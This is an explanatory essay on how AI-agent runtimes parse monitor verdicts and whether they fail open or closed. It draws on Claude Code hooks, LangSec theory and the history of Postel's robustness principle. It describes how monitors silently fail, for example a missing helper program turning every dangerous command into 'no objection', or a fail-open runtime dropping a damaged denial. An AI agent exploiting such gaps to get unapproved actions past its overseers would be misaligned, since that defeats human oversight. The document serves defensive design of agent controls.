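# Strict parsing and fail-closed handling of safety decisions in AI agents

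## Messages between an agent and its monitor, and how they fail

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as produce text. A program called the agent runtime runs the model in a loop. The model proposes an action, the runtime carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. Each proposal is a tool call, a structured instruction to do something such as run a command or edit a file. Many runtimes consult a monitor before they carry out a call. The monitor can be a short script, a person, or a second language model that stands in for a human approver (a reviewer model). It receives a request, a message describing the proposed action, and returns a verdict, such as allow, deny or ask a person.

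Sometimes the monitor returns no usable verdict on a proposed action. Programs crash, networks stall, and a language model asked for one word may write a paragraph. A runtime that then lets the action proceed fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. Whether a verdict is usable depends on how the runtime parses it. Strict parsing accepts only messages that match the specification exactly, while tolerant parsing repairs malformed messages or guesses what they mean. These choices are urgent now because agents run for hours with nobody approving each step.

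### One tool call, from proposal to action

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, follows a single tool call from start to finish. The model proposes the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The monitor is a hook, a program that the user provides and the runtime calls at a fixed point, in this case just before each tool call.

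The runtime writes the request in JSON, a text format that puts named fields between curly braces and wraps names and text values in quotation marks. Cut down to its core, the request looks like this:

```json
{ "tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /tmp/build" } }
```

Bash is the command shell that would run the line. The full request also includes the session ID, the working directory and the current permission mode. The hook starts only if the request passes two filters, one on the tool's name and one on the form of the command. A proposal to run the project's tests would fail the second filter, so the runtime would not start the hook's script and would have no verdict from it.

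The deletion passes both filters. The script extracts the command, searches it for `rm -rf`, and prints a JSON verdict with the value "deny" and a reason. Claude Code reads the verdict, blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The user could also have written the script to return "ask", which lets a person decide, but this only works if someone is there to respond. In an unattended run, Claude Code can deny such a call and pass the hook's reason to the model.

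A monitor can also send its verdict through its exit code, the number a program returns to whatever started it when it ends. By convention, 0 means that the program worked and any other number means that something went wrong. Claude Code treats 2 as an instruction to block the action. The monitor therefore has to use one number to report both whether it worked and what it decided about the tool call.

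The runtime reads a JSON verdict in three steps, and a reply can fail at any of them. It first parses the text, turning characters into fields and values. It then checks the result against a schema, a machine-checkable description of which fields and values a message may contain. Finally, it reads the value and acts on it.

Schemas can also restrict what the model may propose, and this use is easy to mistake for a safety check. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents and keeps the two separate. A JSON schema limits the model to an action that makes sense in the current state, plus a free-text note, and a monitor then decides whether the action may run. The monitor blocked the destructive repair step both when approval was missing and when it was out of date. The experiment counted monitor failures and timeouts as separate outcomes, which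 is good practice, but neither occurred in its four runs.

Formal models of this exchange tend to be tidier than the software. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a monitor allows or denies every request, and the agent gets back one of two fixed values, ok or fail. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe a cycle in which the monitor suspends the tool call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and applies a policy function to that state:

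$$\Pi: \mathcal{S} \to \{\text{Allow}, \text{Block}\}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. If the function returns Block, the monitor stops the call, discards the projected state and sends feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs. This rule is safe in mathematics because the function can only return Block or Allow, so "otherwise" always means Allow. In code, however, the answer may be an empty string or half a sentence. A programmer who copies the rule without first checking that the answer is Block or Allow has built a fail-open runtime, perhaps unintentionally.

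### Seven ways to lose a verdict

The failures differ in what the runtime can observe, and that limits what it can do about them.

- The monitor never starts. A mistyped file path is enough. The shell then typically ends with an exit code such as 127, so the runtime may learn only that something finished with an error.
- The monitor crashes partway. It leaves an error code and perhaps some partial output. In Claude Code a script whose author used exit code 1 to mean "no" looks the same as a script that crashed, because 1 is the customary Unix code for failure and only 2 counts as a refusal.
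- The monitor times out. The runtime waits up to a limit, then cancels the monitor and throws away whatever it printed. Claude Code's usual limits run from 30 seconds for a single question to a model up to 600 seconds for a script.
- The monitor returns unreadable text. The reply does not parse as JSON. One stray line that a user's shell prints at startup can keep Claude Code from reading an otherwise perfect verdict.
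- The reply breaks the schema. It is valid JSON, but a required field is missing or a value has the wrong type.
- The reply carries an unrecognized value. The message is well formed, but the receiver does not know the value or does not act on it. Vocabularies change: Claude Code's hooks once answered "approve" or "block" before a tool call and now answer "allow" or "deny". The runtime still translates the old words. Without that translation, a perfectly legible "block" would reach a program with no instruction for it.
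- The monitor says nothing at all.

A message is malformed if it can't be parsed or if it violates the schema. An unrecognized verdict violates the schema if the schema lists the permitted verdicts. If the schema requires only a string, the verdict passes validation and the code's default branch handles it.

Strict parsing and failing closed do not help when a verdict arrives on time and in the correct format but is wrong. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, a classifier estimates the probability that each of two earlier messages contains sensitive company information, and returns 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.50 to each message separately clears both and allows a call that may leak the information.

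A valid verdict can also fail because of timing. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from a user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. They point out that a delayed operation can outlast its approval if someone withdraws consent while a message is still queued. The runtime then holds a verdict that parses and fits the schema but no longer applies. A correct verdict can also arrive too late to take effect. Anthropic warns that if a hook leaves its decision to a background process, a denial printed after Claude Code has stopped reading does not block the call.

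### When silence means "no objection"

Silence needs separate treatment because it is often a legitimate response. In the deletion example, the script looks for one dangerous pattern. If the command were `rm file.txt`, the script would exit with code 0 and print nothing. Under Claude Code's rules, the hook then has no decision to report, and the tool call moves on to the ordinary permission checks. The hook has not approved the call, so another rule or a person may still refuse it.

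A broken monitor can also produce no output. The exit code is supposed to distinguish it from a healthy monitor that has no objection, with 0 for the healthy one and another number for the broken one, but a failure often doesn't change the exit code. The example script uses a small program called jq to read the JSON request, and Anthropic tells users to install it first. If a user forgets, the line that extracts the command fails and leaves an empty string. The search for `rm -rf` then finds nothing, so the script follows the branch for harmless commands and exits with code 0. Every dangerous command now gets the response that means "no objection", and the only trace is an error message that the user can't read without turning on debug logging.

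Failing closed does not help in this case, because the runtime detects no failure. The fix belongs in the script, which should confirm that it could read the request before it relies on not having found something there.

Losing even the last character of a denial can turn it into an abstention. Claude Code treats a reply that begins with a brace but does not end with one as plain text, and plain text with exit code 0 counts as success without a decision. A runtime can treat every missing reply as a fault only if the format requires a working monitor to always send one. Such a format gives up the convenience of hooks that reply only to deny an action.

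### Strictness and failing closed are separate choices

Strict parsing and failing closed are separate policies, though both sound cautious. Parsing rules determine whether a message counts as a verdict, and the failure rule determines what happens when no message does. In Claude Code, the parsing rules are fixed, while a setting on each script or web hook determines whether a failure blocks the action.

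Suppose a monitor decides to refuse an action and, through a slip in its code, sends this:

```text
{"decision": "deny}
```

The quotation mark after "deny" is missing, so a JSON parser treats the closing brace as part of the text value and reaches the end of the message without finding the end of the value. A person reading the line would have little doubt that the monitor's decision was "deny".

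| | Fail-open | Fail-closed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Strict parsing | The runtime rejects the message, finds itself without a usable verdict, and runs the action. | The runtime rejects the message and blocks the action. |
| Tolerant parsing | The runtime supplies the missing quotation mark, reads "deny" and blocks the action. | The runtime supplies the missing quotation mark, reads "deny" and blocks the action. |

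The action runs in only one of the four cells, the one that combines strict parsing with a fail-open runtime. In that cell, the monitor correctly denied the action and nearly all the characters of its message arrived, but the runtime discarded the denial. A tolerant parser might have recovered it, depending on the kinds of damage the parser can handle. A parser that searches for a familiar word would find "deny", but one that can only restore missing braces would fail, and the fail-open runtime would still run the action. The two tolerant cells therefore differ in outcome only when the parser can't repair the message.

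The strict, fail-closed runtime gets the right result without recovering the monitor's decision. It would also block the action if the damaged word were "allow", so this combination sometimes stops actions the monitor approved. How serious that drawback is depends on how often valid approvals arrive damaged.

The damaged approval also shows the weakness of tolerant parsing. Both tolerant runtimes would repair it and run the action based on a guess. That guess is surely fine when only a quotation mark is missing. It is riskier when the repair drops a condition it could not read, or picks the first familiar word from a paragraph in which a reviewer model had not yet reached a decision. The example therefore makes tolerant parsing look a little better than it is, because the message that broke happened to be a refusal rather than an approval. The internet's robustness principle, which says a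 program should be liberal in what it accepts from others, involves the same tradeoff.

Strict parsing makes a runtime that must fail open more likely to lose denials. In a runtime that fails closed, it causes some work to be refused but removes the need to guess what a malformed message meant.

### Where refusing by default comes from

Refusing by default predates today's agents by half a century. In 1972, a panel chaired by E. L. Glaser advised the US Air Force on computers whose users held different security clearances, could write their own programs, and might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes the panel's solution, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of the kinds of use permitted to that user, and allows only the uses on that list. Anderson (1972), in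 *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, credits the underlying ideas to Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others.

Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed the second requirement because most of it ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks. It failed the third because, with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

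Work on agents still relies on this design. Solko-Breslin and colleagues start from it and assume that an attacker can neither bypass nor disable the monitor. But invoking the monitor every time has become harder. Zhou and Zhang observe that a single action by an agent may set off effects across tools, other agents and outside services, so a check on the first call may not cover everything that follows.

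A monitor that the system always invokes may still fail to answer, and the 1972 design offers little guidance on that problem. Anderson assumed that hardware either works properly or tolerates its own faults, and judged that hardware failures had mattered little for security apart from a few isolated incidents. That assumption was reasonable for a check built into the machine. But a hook is a separate program that exchanges text with the runtime, and a missing helper program or a misplaced quotation mark can keep it from answering even when the hardware works properly.

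A closer precedent for the fail-closed rule is fail-safe defaults, one of eight design principles for protecting information in computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. Under this principle, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by Glaser, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to block legitimate access, and somebody soon complains, whereas a bug in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to allow access that should be denied, which goes unnoticed in ordinary use.

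The principle applies almost directly to verdicts. A runtime that acts only after reading "allow" will block the action after a crash, a timeout, an unknown word or the denial with the missing quotation mark, while one that stops only after reading "deny" will run the action in all of those cases. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of objects that a designer had not considered properly, so applying their reasoning to broken messages extends it slightly. They also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

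In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, Massacci writes that security designers have long read "fail-safe" as "deny access", and argues that this may no longer be sufficient for cars, planes and connected devices. Denying access is a safe default only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for a machine in motion. Some agents are in a similar position. If the monitor of an incident-response agent times out halfway through a repair, blocking the next step prevents a possible mistake but leaves the system half repaired.

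## What formal language theory says about accepting messages

Strict parsing assumes that a program can tell whether a message matches its specification. Writing such a program is easy for a field that holds one of four words, but impossible for some formats, because the program would have to solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a school of computer security based on this difference. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began developing its foundations in 2009 for internet protocols and file formats, but the argument applies to any program that has to accept or reject a message.

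A formal language is a set of strings. Examples include the set that contains only "allow" and "deny" and the infinite set of all well-formed JSON texts. According to LangSec's mission statement, programmers should define a program's valid inputs as such a set before they write any code that uses those inputs. A common way to define the set is with a grammar, a list of rules that generates every string in the set and no others. The code that receives messages then acts as a recognizer, which rejects every string outside the set and turns each string inside it into structured data, such as an object with named fields. The rest of the program uses only this structured data.

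### Recognition before processing

Much software scatters its checks through the code that does the work, and each function tests only the piece of the message it is about to use. This is a shotgun parser, and *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs* (Bratus and Patterson, 2012) calls it "the deadliest of patterns". *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues) explains that if the program finds an error late in a message, it has already acted on the earlier part and can no longer reject the message as though it had never arrived.

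The same problem can arise with verdicts. Claude Code lets a hook return a changed version of the tool's input together with its decision. A carelessly written runtime might swap in the changed input as soon as it reads that field, and only then find that the decision is misspelled. Unless the programmer wrote code to undo the swap, the runtime now holds input that no valid verdict approved.

LangSec recommends checking each message once, completely, at the point where it enters. This addresses an old complaint, which Momot and colleagues quote from 1973, that a well-formedness check before every operation would often take more computation than the useful work.

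### How much power a format demands

Recognizers are harder to build for some formats than for others. The linguist Noam Chomsky ranked languages by the power of the machine needed to recognize them, and LangSec uses a five-level version of his hierarchy. In the table, a question is decidable if there is a single program that always finishes with the correct answer.

| Level | Machine required | Example | Is validity decidable? | Is it decidable whether two grammars give the same language? |
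| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Regular | A fixed number of states | One of four verdict words | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States plus a stack, with one possible move at each step | JSON nested to any depth | Yes | Yes |
| General context-free | States plus a stack, with guessing | Text that reads the same backwards, with no mark in the middle | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Memory that grows with the message | Text that must repeat an earlier identifier of any length | Yes | No |
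| Recursively enumerable | A Turing machine, the general model of a computer | Programs that eventually stop | No | No |

A stack lets a machine check nested braces by recording each opening brace and removing it when the matching one closes. A machine with only a fixed number of states can't keep track of the braces once they are nested deeply enough. This is why a regular expression, the pattern-matching tool many programmers try first, can't validate JSON of arbitrary depth.

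LangSec recommends that message formats be no more complex than deterministic context-free languages. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues name JSON as arguably the closest match to what they recommend for exchanging nested data. An unambiguous grammar does not guarantee that a format stays within this limit. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) state that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic, but this reverses the correct implication, which is that every deterministic context-free language has an unambiguous grammar. The backwards-reading text in the table also has an unambiguous grammar, yet it needs a machine that guesses where the middle is.

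### Why some formats defeat every validator

Turing's halting problem is to write a program that can determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. No such program exists. If one did, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, so the first program's answer would be wrong either way.

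No validator can be right about every message when messages can carry arbitrary programs and their validity depends on what those programs do. For example, suppose a message is valid only if the script it contains never deletes the user's files. For any program, we can write a script that first runs the program in isolation, where it can't delete anything, and then deletes the files. That script is invalid exactly when the program stops, so a perfect validator would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

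A recognizer for a language at the top of the Chomsky hierarchy may never finish on an invalid message, which Sassaman and colleagues describe as a denial of service through syntax alone. A runtime waiting for such a recognizer would time out.

The theorem has two limits. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable for them in principle, though Momot and colleagues note that deciding it is often impractical. The theorem also rules out only an exact validator. A validator that sometimes refuses harmless messages can be both simple and safe.

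### Why two parsers can be impossible to compare

Agents and their monitors exchange text that at least two programs have to read, so it matters whether those programs parse it the same way. But no algorithm can take any two context-free grammars and decide whether they generate the same language. Momot and colleagues cite a 1969 paper by John Hopcroft for this result.

The standard proof goes back to halting. Write out a complete run of some program $P$, step by step, as one long string. Call any string flawed if it is not a correct record of $P$ running to its end. A machine with a stack that is free to guess can recognize all the flawed strings, because it only has to guess where one mistake lies and compare the two neighbouring steps. (The record writes every other step backwards, so that the stack can line them up.) The flawed strings therefore form a context-free language, and its grammar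 $G_P$ follows mechanically from the program. If $P$ never stops, no correct record exists and every string is flawed:

$$L(G_P) = \Sigma^{*} \iff P \text{ never stops}$$

Here $L(G_P)$ is the language the grammar generates and $\Sigma^{*}$ is the set of all strings. A grammar for $\Sigma^{*}$ is easy to write. An algorithm that could compare any two grammars could compare that grammar with $G_P$, and so decide whether any given program stops.

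The proof depends on guessing, which a deterministic machine can't do. Géraud Sénizergues later proved that equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, which is LangSec's main reason for limiting input languages to that class. Momot and colleagues admit that his method is hardly practical for working developers and advise generating every parser from the same grammar instead.

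Limiting messages to deterministic context-free languages still leaves gaps. A tester may only need to know that a runtime accepts nothing outside the specification, which means checking that the specification's language contains the runtime's. Sassaman and colleagues note in their 2011 report that this is undecidable for deterministic context-free languages. It is decidable for regular languages, which is a good reason to use one for verdicts. Two parsers can also accept the same texts but interpret them differently. If a JSON object contains the same field twice, one parser may keep the first value and another the last.

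The theorems concern arbitrary grammars, and a programmer can often prove that two particular small grammars match. In the article on network stacks, Sassaman and colleagues make the stronger LangSec claim that a system cannot in practice be made secure if its inputs cannot be simply parsed. This claim concerns software and the people who write it, so it needs evidence from actual flaws.

### Seven classes of error

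Momot and colleagues sort input-handling mistakes into seven classes, most of them with well-known casualties:

- Shotgun parsing.
- Input-handling code with more power than the job needs. The search engine Elasticsearch accepted query scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to sanitize them, but attackers could still run code of their own.
- A format more complex than deterministic context-free. Contracts on the Ethereum blockchain are full programs, and thieves used their capacity for recursion to drain an investment fund called The DAO.
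- Differing interpretations of one format. Android once checked an app's signature with one parser and installed the app with another.
- An incomplete specification. One flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came from a standard that explained how to handle a field but hardly when a sender could use it.
- An overloaded field. In a protocol for setting clocks, the field that named the sender's key could also mean that no authentication was required, and the sender filled in that field.
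- Permissive processing of invalid input. In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL answered requests whose contents were shorter than their stated length.

Claude Code's exit codes are an overloaded field in this sense because they report both whether a script worked and what it decided. The taxonomy also applies to the denial with the missing quotation mark. Momot and colleagues say that a program should reject input that lacks its closing marker rather than "helpfully" add one. Attackers have learned to write input that becomes harmful only after the repair, and an outside checker can't tell which defects a given program will repair.

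Their advice on absent fields is less useful for verdicts. They suggest that a program infer whether an optional element is present from whether it appears in the message, which would again make a missing verdict ambiguous.

To test the taxonomy, they reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them (74.5%), and they attribute 13 of those mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The other 12 of the 47 mostly involved cryptography or concurrency, which LangSec does not address.

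This is decent evidence for checking messages completely and rejecting bad ones. It is much weaker evidence for the complexity ceiling, because Momot and colleagues assigned none of the 47 to a format beyond deterministic context-free. The estimate also covers only one library and comes from LangSec's proponents, who judged each flaw after the fact.

### A patch for the robustness principle

Jon Postel's robustness principle, to be conservative in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts, appears to contradict strict parsing. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that people have misread it. An early version told programs to accept a message with technical errors if its meaning was still clear. Judging whether a damaged message is clear requires knowing which other messages the sender could have meant, so clarity depends on the format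 as a whole.

This is a good test for damaged verdicts. A denial that has lost its closing quotation mark is still clear if the only possible verdicts are "allow" and "deny". If the format also permits "deny-once" and "deny-always", a reply that breaks off after "deny" could be any of three verdicts.

Their patch replaces liberal acceptance with the instruction "Be definite about what you accept." It adds that programmers should generate the recognizer from a grammar, treat computing power in input-handling code as a privilege, and reduce that power wherever possible. A program can be definite and still support a faulty sender. Momot and colleagues advise writing that sender's messages into the specification. Claude Code's documented translation of the old verdict words "approve" and "block" fits that advice.

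Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus do endorse one kind of tolerance relevant to unrecognized verdicts. Under a 1989 internet standard, if a protocol defines four error codes, software may log a fifth but must not break when it receives one. Sassaman and colleagues approve because an unknown value in a fixed field does not change how the program parses the rest of the message. Their reasoning covers only parsing. Software that ignores an unknown error code loses a little information, but a runtime that logs an unknown verdict and carries on may be ignoring a refusal.

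### A decision of four words

LangSec's advice fits one part of Claude Code's verdict format almost perfectly. A hook that refuses a tool call prints something like this:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "This would delete the build folder"
  }
}
```

The decision can be allow, deny, ask or defer, where "defer" pauses the agent so that another program can collect an answer. These four words form a finite formal language. A machine with sixteen states recognizes it: fifteen for the prefixes of the four words, including the empty string and the complete words, and one for everything else. In practice a programmer would compare the value with four constants. Validity is trivial to decide, and a test suite can cover every valid value.

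The decision is a field in an ordinary JSON object. The reason is free text, and a recognizer only has to find where it ends. However, a hook may also return changed tool input, which can contain a shell command, so the complete verdict is sometimes far more complex than its decision field.

The rules for a script's output widen the language much further. Under Anthropic's rules, plain text with exit code 0 counts as a success, so nearly every string, including "I would deny this", is a valid reply in LangSec's terms, and even a flawless recognizer has little to reject. Hooks that answer over the web have a narrower language, in which the same plain text is an error.

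### The command inside the request

The request is also JSON, and its command field is also a string, but that string holds a Bash command. Bash is a full programming language that can start any other program on the machine. A monitor that identifies exactly those commands that delete a user's files is therefore impossible to build, for the same reason as the validator.

In Claude Code, a filter decides whether a Bash command should trigger a hook. Anthropic's documentation describes this filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for hard rules. When Claude Code can't determine which commands a line would run, it calls the hook anyway. This seems right, because the uncertainty then leads to one more check.

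A monitor could get around the theorem by accepting only a few simple forms of command and refusing the rest, or sending them to a person. Sassaman and colleagues report a similar solution for SQL, the database query language, which became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries. Developers define the small subset of SQL that an application needs and build a parser for that subset alone. A monitor restricted in this way would be only as safe as the subset it accepts. It would also refuse many harmless commands, which would make agents less useful, since part of their value is that they can write unusual ones.

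Narrower tools help too. Claude Code's file tools put the path in its own field, and the runtime expands relative paths before it calls the hook, so a script doesn't have to recognize every way of writing the same location. But on Windows the path still arrives with backslashes, so a script that compares it with a pattern that uses forward slashes never finds a match. Anthropic's remedy is to convert the separators before comparing.

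Poll's *LangSec revisited* explains why better parsers would not solve the problem of shell commands. Poll distinguishes flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it to another system. In a forwarding flaw, such as the insertion of hostile text into a database query, the receiving system parses its input correctly and executes it. That capability is intentional, but the system's designers accidentally exposed it to the wrong people. A tool call containing a shell command forwards a string in the same way.

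Poll criticizes LangSec because nearly all the work at its annual workshop concerns processing flaws, and because the seven-part taxonomy lacks many of the patterns and remedies that matter for forwarding. Strings are the main source of forwarding flaws. They are unparsed by definition, and an interface that accepts one often introduces a second language. Poll recommends replacing strings with structured data, using types that separate trusted from untrusted content. Shotgun parsing, which programmers should eliminate according to LangSec, may be unavoidable in forwarding because the receiving system has to do some parsing of its own.

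The free-text reason in a verdict deserves the same suspicion. Claude Code shows a denial's reason to the model, which interprets it as language. If a hook copies part of an untrusted file into its reason, that text reaches the model inside a valid verdict.

### What a recognizer cannot settle

A recognizer can't catch a well-formed verdict that is wrong. In their LangSec work, Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that even a provably correct parser "lacks the magical power to make the system unexploitable".

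A program can also mishandle a valid message after parsing it. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) examined ten vulnerabilities and exploits from the summer of 2020 and found several in which the program mishandled input that its specification allowed. In one case, setting a correctly formatted picture as wallpaper made some Android phones restart endlessly, because a later colour calculation overflowed. Ali and colleagues distinguish the inputs a program is meant to handle from the often smaller set it handles correctly, and recommend closing the gap by narrowing the grammar or fixing the program.

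Claude Code's "defer" verdict is a milder case of this gap. The value is part of the format, so a schema check would always accept it, but the runtime acts on it only in non-interactive runs, and only when the model makes a single tool call in that turn. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the hook's result.

The largest omission in the theory of recognizers is a rule for handling a pending action when the runtime rejects the verdict on it. Under LangSec, a program stops processing an invalid message. That is usually enough for a network packet or a font file, because the danger is in the message itself. With a verdict, the danger is in the action awaiting approval, which is still pending after the runtime rejects the message.

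A designer can derive the fail-closed rule from "full recognition before processing", one of LangSec's slogans, by treating the tool call and its verdict as a single input that is valid only if the verdict is "allow" and belongs to that call. The slogan then forbids running the call without a usable approval. But the result depends on how the designer defines a valid input. A runtime that counted a call with no verdict as valid would also satisfy the slogan, and it would fail open.

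### Adoption, and two attempts with agents

LangSec has influenced research more than software. Ali and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, few developers had adopted it, and that nobody had studied how usable its parser tools were. They expected it to add little code or running time to large projects but gave no measurements. They also listed flaws that LangSec can't prevent unless invalid input triggers them, including integer overflows and the use of memory after a program has released it.

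*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents a language for messages between agents that stays deterministic context-free even when agents add new vocabulary to it. O'Connor used Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to prove the main properties, including that the parser accepts exactly the messages in the grammar. A separate, faster implementation parses a simple message in 78 nanoseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle for messages as small as verdicts. Every input produces either a result or a definite error, and a runtime can attach a failure rule to a definite error much more easily than to a parser that hangs.

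O'Connor places the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, at the top of the Chomsky hierarchy, together with agents built on language models. The comparison is somewhat uneven because O'Connor rates those systems on everything a message can trigger, including code that a tool runs, while CBCL's guarantees cover only the parser and the step that expands new vocabulary. A CBCL message that asked a tool to run a shell command would still raise the same difficulties.

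CBCL's grammar also can't check that a reply carries the same identifier as an earlier message. This limit matters because a verdict has to match its request, but ordinary code can do this check. Momot and colleagues recommend letting the state of a conversation determine which messages are valid. A runtime waiting for the verdict on request 17 can compare the reply's identifier with 17, which is as easy as recognizing the word "allow".

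*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that talk to each other in ordinary prose. A language model translates each incoming message into a closed vocabulary of fields and values, and a conventional program checks the translation before the assistant receives it. Another model learns the vocabulary beforehand from harmless conversations. Even if an attacker manipulates the translating model, the program will reject any field outside the vocabulary. The same arrangement would prevent a reviewer model's stray paragraphs from reaching a runtime, but a manipulated or mistaken model could still choose the wrong permitted word.

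## What internet protocols learned from tolerating bad input

LangSec's call for definite input conflicts with the best-known rule in internet engineering, that an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet specifications, put the rule into *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), which defined how packets travel between networks. He included it because he expected programmers to interpret parts of the specification differently, even though he had tried to make it explicit.

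Even liberal receivers had to be able to parse every optional part of a packet header, although senders could leave those parts out.

### From a remark to a rule

Postel repeated the principle in 1981 in the specification of TCP, the protocol that turns separate packets into a reliable connection. In 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards, extended it to every layer of networking software in *Requirements for Internet Hosts*. This version calls for less trust than the slogan suggests, because it told programmers to prepare for every conceivable error and to assume that malevolent senders would design packets to have the worst possible effect. The rule about a fifth error code also comes from this standard, which told programmers to treat any list of permitted values as incomplete.

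The IETF already saw that tolerating faulty systems forced some administrators to misconfigure correct ones so that the two could communicate. It accepted this as a temporary measure but urged vendors to ship defaults that followed the standard, because otherwise the internet would not converge on full interoperability.

A 1996 restatement, *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, told programmers to tolerate faulty input and, when in doubt, to discard it silently. Discarding a TCP packet does little harm, because the sender resends the data if no acknowledgement arrives. When a fail-open runtime discards a damaged denial, nothing triggers a resend, and the runtime allows the action.

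Most engineers think the robustness principle helped early networks. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, Allman (2011), who wrote the widely used mail server Sendmail, recalls that it was hard to get independently written programs to work together on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor. He gives an example from the first InterOp conference, where vendors of a file-sharing system called NFS met to test their products. Most had tried their software only against itself and possibly against Sun's original. The engineers spent eleven days in one room, arguing late into the night over ambiguities in the specification, and by the end most of the systems worked with each other.

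Tolerant receivers let people deploy software before they had reached that kind of agreement. Even critics of the robustness principle grant that a protocol in use is worth far more than a perfect specification. But how much the principle contributed to the internet's success is a matter of judgment, because nobody can test how the internet of the 1980s would have developed with strict receivers.

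### The case against tolerance

*On the Design of Application Protocols* (Rose, 2001) gives the first clear account of how tolerating bad input causes harm. In its example, a new program with a mistake in it at first communicates with only some of the existing programs. If those tolerate the mistake, the program's author doesn't learn of it, and the program spreads a little. The same thing happens with several other faulty programs. Eventually they all connect to a stricter program and fail, but by then many people depend on them.

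A small calculation shows how much depends on the number of strict programs. Suppose a fraction $p$ of existing programs rejects a particular mistake, and the new program meets $n$ of them, chosen at random, before release. The chance that its author finds out is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten programs read the same malformed output, the chance that at least one rejects it is about 40% when one program in twenty is strict and 99.9% when half are. The author of a hook for a coding agent will often test it against a single runtime, and then finds out about a mistake only if that runtime's parser is strict enough to reject the hook's output.

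Rose recommended explicit consistency checks even where they add overhead. BEEP, the protocol framework Rose presents, gives each message a sequence number, a byte count and a closing marker, which catch most programming errors.

Allman's reconsideration ten years later is more balanced. Allman imagines a packet format with a reserved field that senders must set to zero and receivers don't check. Tolerance works as intended here, because a later version of the protocol can use the field without breaking older receivers. But some senders never clear the field and transmit whatever was in memory, and others use it for their own purposes. Nobody notices until the new version tries to use the field and it already contains unrelated data.

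Sendmail had made a similar mistake. When a sender's address lacked a domain name, the program added the local one. This worked in most companies but went wrong at firms that hosted mail for many customers, and it put little pressure on developers of the faulty software to correct it. The repair was a guess about what the sender meant, as in the earlier example of the verdict with a missing quotation mark.

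Allman wanted programs to be very strict with the certificates used for digital signatures, because a stray character in one could be part of an attack. But he thought websites were too strict when they refused email addresses containing a plus sign, which are legal. He concluded by recommending the robustness principle in moderation, which is sensible but gives programmers little guidance.

In the draft *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim* (2015), Martin Thomson, then at Mozilla, proposed replacing the maxim with the principle that protocols and their implementations "should be maximally strict". He preferred a fatal error even for a minor fault that the software could have recovered from, because a fatal error gives people a reason to fix the cause. He also warned that unthinking strictness could do harm, and left designers to judge how strict to be.

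In 2017, engineers on the IETF's mailing list objected to a proposed rule that protocols should "fail noisily" on bad or undefined input. Klensin (2017) agreed with Brian Carpenter that the rule was good for prototypes but poor for production software, where some faults call for ignoring part of a message, some for discarding all of it, and others for an error reply or a log entry. Klensin added that the robustness principle had saved the IETF years of work, whereas efforts to specify every case in a rival family of protocols had produced documents that people never finished or could not implement.

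In another reply, the writer argued that a receiver can fail on input the specification forbids but should stay neutral about anything the specification doesn't mention, such as an unused bit. The writer also pointed out that noisy failure invites denial-of-service attacks, since an attacker can stop the software just by sending a bad message. Huitema (2017), however, thought Thomson had described a real problem, in which software that deviates from a standard gains market share because others tolerate it, and then blocks changes to the standard.

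*The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018) shifted the emphasis from punishing errors to maintaining specifications. In Thomson's view, Postel wrongly assumed that a published specification could not change. If it can, people can correct an ambiguity in the text instead of making every receiver work around it forever.

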